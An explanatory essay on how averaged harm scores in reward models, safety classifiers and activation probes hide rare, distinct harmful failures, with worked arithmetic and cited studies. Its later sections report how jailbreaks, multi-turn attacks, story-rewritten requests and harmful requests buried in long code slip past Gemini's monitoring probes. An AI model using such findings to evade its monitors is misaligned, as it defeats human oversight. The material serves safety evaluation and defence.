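# Summarizing harmful AI behavior by averages: what is lost and what the alternatives offer

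## What an average keeps and what it drops

Language models can fail in many ways, such as explaining how to make a poison or encouraging suicide when someone is in crisis. People who try to prevent such failures usually score how harmful each response is, then average thousands of these scores, both when they train a model and when they judge whether it is safe to release. This takes few resources and often works, but the average can look acceptable even when a small, unusual group of responses is very harmful. Researchers are increasingly studying how often that happens and what could replace the average.

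Much of this research concerns "multimodal" distributions, which have several peaks. This sense of the word is unrelated to models that handle both text and images.

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses to give any response a score, which developers use to train another model. A cost model is trained the same way but scores harmfulness. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a cost model whose scores rise with harmfulness, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. They first formulated the requirement that every response score zero or less. Reinforcement learning offered no straightforward way to guarantee that, so they limited the average score instead.

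A classifier sorts texts into categories such as harmful and harmless, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. A safety filter is a classifier that blocks or flags prompts or responses in a deployed system. Activations are the vectors of numbers a language model computes as it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. Running a probe adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway.

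### A thousand responses

Suppose a cost model scores 1,000 responses from one language model. Of these, 990 have a cost of -1, which is safe, and 10 have a cost of +8, which is plainly harmful. The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number:

(990 × -1 + 10 × 8) / 1,000 = -0.91

If every response from another language model had a cost of exactly -0.91, its mean cost would be the same as the mixed model's, and both would pass a limit of zero. Yet the mixed model gives ten harmful responses in every thousand, while the other model would give none.

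A mode is a peak of a distribution, where cases bunch together in a cluster. The mixed model has two modes, at -1 and +8, and the uniform model has one. A mixture is a weighted sum of simpler distributions, with weights that add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.99 for the cluster at -1 and 0.01 for the cluster at +8. The tail is the far end of a distribution, where the extreme values lie. The ten responses at +8 are the mixed model's harmful tail.

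In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to the formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. The same problem arises with the thousand responses. A set with five responses at +17 and 995 at -1 also averages -0.91, and so does a set with 90 responses at 0, which still count as safe, and 910 at -1. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that a single number is "not a big enough concept" for risk, and proposed a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of that much damage or more.

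### Three ways a mean loses a group

Dilution is the simplest way an average loses information. A group that makes up a share a of the cases, at a distance D from the rest, moves the mean by a × D. The ten harmful responses make up a share of 0.01 and are 9 away from the others, so they move the mean by only 0.09, from -1 to -0.91.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that limiting the average harm from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a new task, can still allow large harm on some tests. Fine-tuning can worsen a model's behavior on safety tests, and a developer might cap the average worsening at μ. A share α of the tests can still worsen by more than τ whenever α × τ is smaller than μ. If that share worsens by slightly more than τ and the other tests don't change, the average stays within the cap. For example, under a cap of 0.1, one test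 in a hundred can worsen by more than 9.

The same arithmetic also gives Markov's inequality: if no test can improve and offset the damage, the share of tests that worsen by τ or more cannot exceed μ / τ, where μ is the average worsening. A cap of 0.1 on the average therefore allows at most one test in 90 to worsen by 9 or more. This limit is real but loose for anyone who worries about one case in a thousand.

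A mean doesn't always hide a few extreme cases. The statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of 10,000 random numbers from a Cauchy distribution, a symmetric curve with very heavy tails. Their median, or middle value, is -0.016. Their mean is 3.70, well above the vast majority of the numbers, because a few values are enormous; the largest is about 89,000. The mean is more informative about such extremes than the median, which for the mixed model is -1 and would stay there even if the ten harmful responses scored a million each for harm. A small group disappears from the mean only when its distance from the rest is limited, as it often is in safety scores. If judges label each response 0 for safe and 1 for harmful, a group of responses can't raise the mean by more than its share of the total, however harmful those responses are.

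Cancellation is worse than dilution because it removes even Markov's guarantee. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the example of two responses with costs of -10 and +5. Their mean of -2.5 passes a limit of zero, though one of the two is unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation", meaning that an excessively cautious answer to one person offsets a harmful answer to another. In the mixed model, eight responses at -1 offset each one at +8, so as many as 111 of the thousand could cost +8 without the mean rising above zero. Peng and colleagues also found the problem in practice. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe, and further training against the average limit did not make it safer. Dai and colleagues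 did include an adjustable margin that makes the limit stricter, but the mixed model would pass even a limit of -0.9.

The mean can also be a value that no case has, as with the mixed model's -0.91. This matters little here, since -0.91 is close to -1, but if half the responses had a value of -10 and half +10, the mean of 0 would describe none of them. In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) studied this problem in neural networks trained to minimize squared error, which learn the average of the correct answers for each input. That average need not be correct. A robot arm can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down, but if the two sets of joint angles are averaged, the hand misses. Bishop's remedy was a network that outputs a mixture distribution.

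He made an exception for classification. When the answers are category labels, the average is the probability of each category, which is what one needs to choose between them. If the only question about a response is whether it is harmful, an average of 0s and 1s over responses like it may be all a filter needs. This is a good reason to take single summaries seriously, provided the responses are alike in the respects that matter.

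### Rare, severe and distinct

Discussions of hidden failures tend to confuse three properties. A failure is rare if it makes up a small share of cases, and severe if it does a lot of harm. It is distinct if it belongs to its own failure type, meaning a group of harmful behaviors that resemble each other more than they resemble other harmful behaviors. For example, if ten responses in a thousand share an odd, faintly rude joke, that failure is rare and distinct but not severe.

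A severe failure may belong to the same population as milder ones. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) contrasts two accounts of catastrophes in nature and in markets. On the usual account, a catastrophe is an event that started small and kept growing, so large and small events come from one population with one mechanism. "Dragon-kings" are extreme events from a different population, produced by an amplifying mechanism that is not fully active in other events. The name alludes to monarchs, who are far richer than one would predict from their subjects' wealth. If a chatbot is often a little too frank about drug doses and occasionally far too frank, its failures fit the usual account. If it is careful about doses except when the question is embedded in computer code, its failures look more like dragon-kings. Sornette and Ouillon concede that the two are hard to tell apart, partly because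 extreme events supply so little data.

Distinct groups need not produce separate peaks either. Schilling, Watkins and Watkins (2002), in *Is Human Height Bimodal?*, found a single peak in the combined heights of US men and women in their twenties, although statistics teachers often use height as an example of a distribution with two peaks. In the survey data they used, the men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, a gap of 5.2 inches, and the standard deviation (the typical spread around the mean) within each sex was a little under 3 inches. Two bell curves of equal size and spread produce two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Groups of unequal size need a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations when the smaller group holds 30% of the cases, and about 4.1 when it holds 1%. A histogram of harm scores with one peak is therefore weak evidence that there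 is only one type of harm, and the evidence is weakest when the other types are rare.

A distribution with two peaks can also mislead. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained splits responses into a safe cluster and an unsafe one, but the split doesn't show how many types of failure the unsafe cluster contains.

How much a rare failure matters depends on its severity. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), an evaluation of chatbots in mental health crises, treats even rare harmful answers as unacceptable because one failure to support a suicidal person may be catastrophic. It therefore prefers the tail to the mean as a measure of safety. This argument depends only on severity, so it would hold even if every bad answer were an extreme case of one familiar fault.

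### What one averages over

A mean is always taken over some kind of thing, and whether the distribution has one peak or several can depend on which kind.

If five judges score a response 0 for harm and five score it 10, the mean is 5, a score that no judge gave. The two peaks in these scores come from disagreement among the judges, so they are not evidence about whether the model fails in one way or several.

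The share of prompts that produce failures depends on who chose the prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) concerns behaviors, such as runaway consumption of computing resources, that are too rare under ordinary prompts to show up in average-case tests but disproportionately harmful when they occur. Red teaming, the deliberate search for prompts that make a model fail, finds such behaviors, but it changes the mix of prompts and so cannot show how often ordinary users would meet them. Even without red teaming, averaging over different kinds of prompts hides large differences between them. In *Between Help and Harm*, GPT-4o mini's mean score ranged from 3.67 on prompts about suicidal thoughts to 4.96 on prompts with no crisis, where higher is better.

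A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so each prompt has a distribution of possible responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they answered once, choosing the most likely word at each step. With 10,000 random samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%, a difference of about ten percentage points that the one-answer test did not show.

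Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own probability of producing a bad answer, and find that much of the risk often sits in the few queries where this probability is highest. Ten harmful responses in the thousand could come from 1,000 queries that each fail 1% of the time, or from ten queries that always fail and 990 that never do. The harm from the responses looks alike in both cases, but the queries' failure probabilities have one peak in the first case and two in the second. A developer could find and fix the ten queries responsible only in the second case. Even then, they are hard to find when tests contain hundreds or thousands of queries and deployed models answer billions a day.

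One can average over the words in a single text. If 50 words in a text of 10,000 score +8 and the rest score -1, the mean is -0.955, barely above the -1 it would be without the high scores. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found this problem in long prompts and designed probes that use the highest-scoring words instead of the mean. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by contrast, averaged over short runs of neighboring words to keep one stray high score from flagging a harmless text. Averaging suppresses both noise and small groups of meaningful high scores, so the right amount depends on which of the two a spike is likely to be.

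Finally, one can average activations. For example, in a space with two coordinates, suppose the average safe text is at (0, 0). Of 100 harmful texts, 99 are at (10, 0) and one, of a different type, is at (0, 10). Their average is (9.9, 0.1), which points almost exactly at the common type. A detector that scores texts by how far they lie in that direction would give the common type 99 times the score of the rare one. Yet both types might have a cost of +8, and the harmful texts would then form one peak in cost but two in activations.

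Researchers who agree on this arithmetic can still disagree about what to do. One view is that a single summary is enough, because a well-trained score or boundary catches rare failures along with common ones. A second is that types of harm differ so much that they need separate models. Entesari and Fazlyab, like Peng and colleagues, propose that developers constrain the worst outcomes directly, whatever their type. A fourth view is that developers should model safe behavior instead and flag anything outside it.

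## How reward models, classifiers and filters reduce many harms to one number

People who judge chatbot responses disagree, and the responses they object to go wrong in different ways. Yet a safety system usually acts on a single number for each response or prompt. Developers produce that number by averaging over judges when they train a reward model, over types of harm when they train a classifier, over examples when they compute a direction in a model's activations, and over words when they score a long text.

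### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a score r and assumes that a judge prefers response A to response B with probability

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. To train the model, developers collect pairs of responses along with the judges' choices, and adjust the scores to minimize the average of this loss over all pairs:

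loss = -ln P(chosen response beats rejected response)

Suppose 100 judges compare two answers to a question about household chemicals. Ninety choose answer A because it is more helpful, and ten choose B because they consider A harmful. The average loss is lowest when the formula gives A a 90% chance of winning, which happens when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2.

That gap doesn't show why the ten objected. It would be the same whether they found A distasteful or thought it could kill someone. It would also be the same if all 100 judges thought A slightly better and each had a 10% chance of clicking the wrong button.

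The next stage of training can widen the difference. Developers train a chatbot to earn high scores while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), explains that the ideal solution multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(k × r), where r is the response's score and k is larger the harder the training pushes for high scores. If A and B start out equally likely and k is 1, the chatbot gives A nine times as often as B, which matches the judges' split. If k is 2, it gives A 81 times as often, and B, which ten judges thought safer, appears about 1% of the time.

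Many developers also replace the judges' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The data then show A winning every time and leave out the ten objections. No finite gap between the two scores minimizes the loss in that case, so the gap grows until some other part of the training stops it.

### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects judges' choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity or instructions. Its example is a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income customers, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers are high-income and lose 1 unit of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning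 the grant then adds 3.2 units on average. But 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out, so mentioning it scores about 1.4 lower than not mentioning it.

Their main theorem shows that, with unlimited data and a score for each response that can take any value, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating another response picked at random. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof using an identity they trace back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. When the loss is at its minimum, the average win rate that the model predicts for each response equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate rises with the response's own score, so a response that wins more often must have a higher score.

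A response's Borda count is also its average percentile among all responses, taken over the hidden contexts. Suppose answer A is at the 95th percentile for 90% of judges and in last place for the other 10%, while a more cautious answer B is at the 80th percentile for everyone. Their averages are 85.5 and 80, so A ranks higher. A would still rank higher if the minority thought it a thousand times more dangerous, because they already rank it last. Comparisons therefore lose information about severity that an ordinary mean keeps. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model trained by least squares on numerical ratings does learn the average rating, which changes with severity.

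Hidden context can also be harmless if it adds the same kind of random noise to every response, because the learned ranking then matches the ranking by average usefulness. Tired or careless judges may well add noise of this kind. The learned ranking goes wrong when objections concentrate on particular responses, which would happen if those responses shared a distinct type of failure that only some judges notice or were asked to look for.

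Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the context stays hidden, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average usefulness, even from unlimited comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that learning this ranking requires information about the annotators, even with only two responses and two types of user.

A ranking by Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the data. Suppose 60% of judges prefer a refusal to a risky answer, so the refusal ranks first. Then someone adds a slightly clumsier paraphrase of the risky answer, which every judge ranks just below the original. The refusal beats each of the other two responses 60% of the time. But the risky answer now ranks first with an average of 70%, because it beats the refusal 40% of the time and its paraphrase 100% of the time. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models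 produce many such near-duplicates, because their responses cluster around a few ways of answering.

### A distribution instead of a score

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed giving each response a distribution of possible scores. One version of their model outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve. The other outputs a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so its distribution can have two peaks. Training adjusts the distributions to fit the judges' choices between pairs of responses, using the chance that a score drawn at random from one response's distribution is higher than a score drawn from the other's.

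In the example of the 100 judges, suppose all of the disagreement in the bell-curve version is about A's score and none is about B's. A's mean is then 1.28 standard deviations above B's score, but A's 1st percentile is about 1.05 standard deviations below B's score. A developer would therefore choose A by comparing means but B by comparing 1st percentiles.

Siththaranjan and colleagues experimented with HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which judges were told to choose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on all of it has no input showing which instruction the judges followed. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, each paired with a safe response and a harmful one. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed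 to cut down a stop sign. The table shows how often each reward model gave the harmful response the higher score, and how often it agreed with human judges about helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
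| Bell curve, compared by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, compared by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several scores, compared by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several scores, compared by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both distributional models did better than the single score when they used the 1st percentile, but worse when they used the mean. The improvement was larger for the version that can represent two peaks. The model trained only on harmlessness did far better still, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, and training it requires a record of which instruction each judge followed.

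A developer can also use the distributions to detect that something important is missing from the inputs, though not to identify what it is. The sign is that the responses themselves account for a low share of the variation in scores. With the bell-curve version, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined.

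This experiment is good evidence that averaging two conflicting instructions makes a reward model easier to fool. It is weaker evidence about rare failures, because each instruction covered half the data. It also tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

### What a single score costs

Later work has tried to measure the loss. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the single score as the utility function of a "mythical" user and ask how well real users fare when a chatbot serves that user. They define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any chatbot could achieve to the average utility the method delivers. Distortion depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the response they like more. If β is 5, someone who finds one response perfect and the other worthless picks the perfect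 one 99.3% of the time.

With one comparison per person, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^-β) / (1 - e^-β)

For β = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the achievable average. Nash learning is one method that reaches this bound. It looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons, instead of using a single score. Standard training with one reward model can have about twice this distortion when β is large, and exponentially more if the chatbot must also stay close to its starting point. These are worst cases, and most real disagreements are probably milder.

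An average can be good even when one group is served badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning so that its distortion guarantee holds for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08 with this method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. The developer has to name the groups in advance and be able to tell who belongs to them, so a type of harm that nobody has listed gets no protection. The same guarantee also takes about ten times as much data in total for a group that makes up 1% of users as for one that makes up 10%.

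Safety may be an exception to some of this, because people disagree about it less than they do about matters of taste. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that if every judge's dislike of unsafe behavior outweighs all their other preferences, a single reward model trained on unlimited data scores every safe option above every unsafe one. They tested this with simulated robots, using data in which judges with one goal contributed ten times as many comparisons as the others. The learned reward still scored safe behavior above unsafe behavior, although it overweighted what the majority wanted.

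This result limits how far one can generalize from the example of the 100 judges. An average still reflects a harm that all the judges recognize and put first, but it can hide one that most of them overlook, or that they were told to ignore while rating helpfulness. An expert in chemistry might notice a dangerous error that nine other judges miss, and their nine ratings would then outweigh the expert's.

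Several newer reward models compute more than one number before reaching a final score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the Bradley-Terry formula is a special case in which the quality of each response follows a single-peaked curve of fixed shape. Its model gives a probability for each rating on a scale, so it can show two peaks where annotators disagree. It was 2.9% to 7.4% more accurate than earlier reward models on standard benchmarks. But those benchmarks count correct choices between responses, so the gain could come entirely from ordinary cases. *MiCRo* (2025) instead fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

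Another approach is to score each kind of harm separately. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model with ten outputs, one for each safety rule, such as not stereotyping people by race or gender, and combined them into a weighted sum. Rules whose ratings were spread more evenly across the scale got less weight, because they had predicted human choices less accurately. A rule that almost every response passes has very uneven ratings, so it gets more weight and its rare violations are not neglected. The sum can still hide a violation, however. With ten equal weights, a response that scores 0 on one rule and 1 on the other nine gets 0.9, and ranks above a response that scores 0.85 on all ten.

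Some reward models write a critique of both responses before choosing one, which could preserve the reason for an objection. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found that 20% to 30% of these models' correct choices came with flawed critiques. Developers usually reward such a model only for its final choice, which it can get right half the time by guessing. Accuracy improved when Wang and colleagues also rewarded critiques that matched those of human judges.

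### One label and one threshold

Developers of safety classifiers often merge weapons, fraud, self-harm and other categories of harm into a single label, "unsafe", because a filter only has to block a text or let it through. They train the classifier to minimize its average loss over all examples, then choose a threshold that keeps false alarms acceptably rare.

A small category has little influence on the average loss. Suppose 20 of 10,000 training examples show one unusual kind of harm, and the classifier gives each only a 5% chance of being unsafe. Each has a loss of about 3, so together they add 0.006 to the average. Lowering the loss on every example by 0.006 would reduce the average as much as eliminating the loss on those 20. A large network may still learn to recognize them, but doing so barely improves the training objective.

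The filter then applies the same threshold to every category, even if their scores differ. Suppose the scores of safe texts follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To keep false alarms at 1%, the developer sets the threshold at 2.33. Texts about fraud average 4 and texts that encourage eating disorders average 2, with the same standard deviation. The filter misses 4.7% of the fraud texts and 63% of those that encourage eating disorders. If fraud makes up 98% of harmful texts and encouragement of eating disorders the other 2%, the overall miss rate is only 5.9%. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 95% of the texts that encourage eating disorders would block 36% of safe texts.

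Whether anyone notices depends on how the results are reported. F1, a common measure, combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful cases caught, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) calculates it in two ways for 15 categories of harm, once by pooling all the cases and once by averaging the categories' F1 scores with equal weight. If the filter in the example names the right category for every harmful text it catches, its pooled F1 for 1,000 harmful texts is 0.97 and its equally weighted average is 0.75.

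A classifier's performance can vary widely across categories of harm. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested several classifiers on 27 risk categories based on the EU's AI Act. The F1 of Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, averaged 0.478, but ranged from 0.053 in the worst category to 0.821 in the best. Part of this variation may exist because Meta did not design the classifier around the AI Act. Even without any averaging, a classifier can do poorly on a category that its developers left out of their definition of "unsafe".

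*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a new classifier, LR-Guard, broken down by type of unsafe content on a standard test set, WildGuardMix. LR-Guard did well in every category, matching a rival classifier in nine, beating it in three and falling slightly behind in two. A single safe-or-unsafe decision can evidently cover many kinds of harm when the training data cover them too.

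A probe's miss rate can also depend on how an attack is delivered. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and set each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted sum of its errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms annoy many people. The probe they chose for further study missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, 8.6% of short, plain attacks, 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and 42.5% of attacks that another AI model had rewritten as stories. The test contained more than 17,000 jailbreaks and only 431 of the rewritten attacks, so pooling all the attacks would give a miss rate of about 4%. Kramár and colleagues avoided hiding these differences by reporting each kind of attack separately and giving each the same weight.

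### One direction

A probe often scores a text by how far its activations lie along one direction. The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activations of safe texts from the average activations of harmful texts. Developers can use the resulting vector, v, to detect harmful texts. They can also try to make a model's behavior safer by subtracting v from its activations while it runs, a technique known as steering.

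Adding v to every safe activation moves the group's center to the center of the harmful group but leaves its shape unchanged. The result matches the harmful group only if that group is a shifted copy of the safe one. Two Gaussians, the many-dimensional version of bell curves, meet this condition if they have the same covariance, which describes how widely the points spread in every direction. The mean and covariance fully determine a Gaussian, so two Gaussians with the same covariance can differ only in their means. For groups of other shapes, equal covariances are not enough. For example, if the safe texts form one cluster and the harmful texts form two, no shift can turn the safe group into the harmful one.

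In the last section's example, 99 harmful texts are at (10, 0), one of a rarer type is at (0, 10), and the average safe text is at (0, 0), so v is (9.9, 0.1). Subtracting v moves the average harmful text onto the average safe text, and moves the common type to (0.1, -0.1), which is very close to it. But the rare type moves to (-9.9, 9.9), a position neither group occupied, and its distance from the average safe text grows from 10 units to 14.

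The averaging causes the problem here, since a straight line can separate these groups. A probe trained to tell harmful texts from safe ones could find the direction (1, 1), which gives both harmful types a score of 10 and the average safe text a score of 0. But if two equally common harmful types were at (10, 0) and (-10, 0), the difference of means would be zero, and no single direction would give both types higher scores than the safe texts. A detector would then need a curved boundary or two separate directions.

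Even when each group is a single Gaussian, the difference of means v may be a poor detector. If the two Gaussians have the same covariance, the best direction is v multiplied by the inverse of that covariance, which gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. Suppose the harmful mean is 3 units above the safe mean on each of two independent coordinates. The first coordinate mostly reflects the topic and has a standard deviation of 10, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here v has an AUROC of 0.66, and the corrected direction has an AUROC of 0.98.

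### One score for a long text

A probe usually gives every word a score and then combines the scores, a step known as pooling. If it pools by taking the mean, a few high scores in a long text barely change the result. If ten words in 10,000 score +5 and the rest score -1, the maximum is 5 but the mean is -0.994. More than 1,600 words would have to score +5 for the mean to pass a threshold of zero.

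Kramár and colleagues measured how much this matters for Gemini, Google's language model. They trained their probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using 3,175 examples, nearly all short. To make long test prompts, they put requests for help with cyberattacks before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

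A linear probe that averaged all the scores missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give important words more weight, missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. The extra weight stops helping once there are enough other words to outweigh the important ones. If each of ten harmful words has 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary word, the ten carry 98% of the weight in a text of 500 words, but about 3% in a text of 900,000.

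Taking the maximum avoids this dilution. One of the new designs, MultiMax, has several sets of learned weights, called heads, and adds up the highest word score from each. It missed 0.4% of long attacks but wrongly flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts. With 20 heads, it missed no attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. Among 900,000 harmless words, a few will probably score high by chance.

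The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighboring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. With equal weights, ten harmful tokens in a row at +5 would still give a score of 5, while a single stray +5 among nine tokens at -1 would give -0.4. The table compares this probe with the alternatives. The last column is the weighted error over all the test sets, with false alarms on ordinary traffic again counted ten times as much as missed attacks.

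| Method | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all words | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

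Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe without a new pooling rule, but required 22 times the resources. Kramár and colleagues also tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it. The best designs used maximums much as MultiMax does, and the final one had a weighted error of 2.53%, about the same as the selected probe's.

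Averages did well where long texts were not an issue. On a dozen other classification tasks, where test texts resembled training texts, the ordinary attention probe was among the best, with a median AUROC of about 0.98. Pooling did worse when texts were longer than in training, because the harmful part then made up a far smaller share of the text.

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model acting as the classifier, and Google has used the findings in probes that now monitor Gemini. The two can also be combined in a cascade, where the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. A cascade doesn't help when the probe scores an unusual attack as clearly safe, because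 the attack is then not passed to the language model.

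## The case for separate types: models represent harms differently

If a language model represented fraud, hate speech and dangerous instructions in the same way, one direction in its activations could cover all of them. Earlier research traced much of a model's refusal of requests to a single direction. Since 2025, researchers have computed separate directions for many kinds of refusal and harm, and most of these directions differ. This is good evidence that a single summary merges categories that a model represents differently. It is weaker evidence that harms form separate modes, or peaks in a distribution, because a distribution with one peak can also produce different directions.

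Researchers usually compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the directions coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space with thousands of coordinates usually have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so two directions with a cosine of 0.5, an angle of 60°, have a lot in common.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

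Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 categories of request. Six involve harm or policy: hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, unqualified professional advice, and two general sets of unsafe requests from different datasets. Four involve requests that a model can't properly answer, because they are incomplete, have no definite answer, need an ability the model lacks, or treat it as a person. The last category came from a test of over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to "annihilate" bed bugs.

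For each category, they took 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. They recorded the model's activations at a fixed position, just before the response begins, and used the difference between the two sets' means as the category's direction. Ten of the categories shared the same pool of harmless prompts, so the differences between their directions come from the prompts that call for a refusal. The table shows some of the results for Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google.

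| Pair of categories | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, help with crimes | 0.92 | 24° |
| Hate speech, inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 30° |
| Help with crimes, professional advice | 0.80 | 37° |
| The two general sets of unsafe requests | 0.66 | 48° |
| Hate speech, incomplete requests | 0.42 | 65° |
| One general set of unsafe requests, incomplete requests | 0.13 | 83° |

The large angles mostly separate harmful requests from unanswerable ones. Joad and colleagues also grouped the 11 directions by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two closest groups. The best division had two clusters, one with the four unanswerable categories and the other with everything else, including every type of harm.

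The types of harm still differ from one another by more than sampling error. When Joad and colleagues drew new samples of prompts about crimes, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.92 between the directions for crimes and hate speech. But the source of the prompts also seems to matter. The two general sets of unsafe requests cover mostly the same topics, yet their directions are less similar than those for hate speech and crimes, whose prompts came from a single dataset.

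Joad and colleagues also tested whether the directions simply reflect subject matter, since a direction for "crime" might only pick up talk of police and money. They had a language model label the topic of every prompt, and found that each of the 11 categories covered many topics, with politics and law appearing in all of them. They then had a model rewrite the prompts in a category to change the reason for refusing but keep the topic. Directions built from the rewritten prompts changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing in four of six cases. In the clearest case, refusals that cited the model's own limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50.

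### Shared features and specific ones

A sparse autoencoder helps explain how directions can differ and still overlap. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a list of thousands. Each feature has its own direction, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as apologies or chemical reactions. Researchers can then check which features two kinds of harm share.

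Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. For each of 11 categories, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered, and kept the top 1,000. In the middle of the three layers, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of these features, whereas two random lists would share about 61. They conclude that refusals have a common core plus a tail of features specific to one or a few categories. They put the core at 893 features in that layer, but this conflicts with their other counts, because every pair of categories would then share at least 893 features, not as few as 767. The overlap may also be inflated, because nearly all the lists used the same harmless prompts for comparison, and a feature that is rare in those prompts could rank high every time.

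The specific features included one for harassment and veiled threats and another for requests to transcribe audio. A language model wrote these descriptions from the prompts that activated each feature most, and some descriptions changed depending on which set of prompts was used. One feature seemed to concern missing attachments when described from the full data, but malware and the exposure of private information when described from the prompts about crime.

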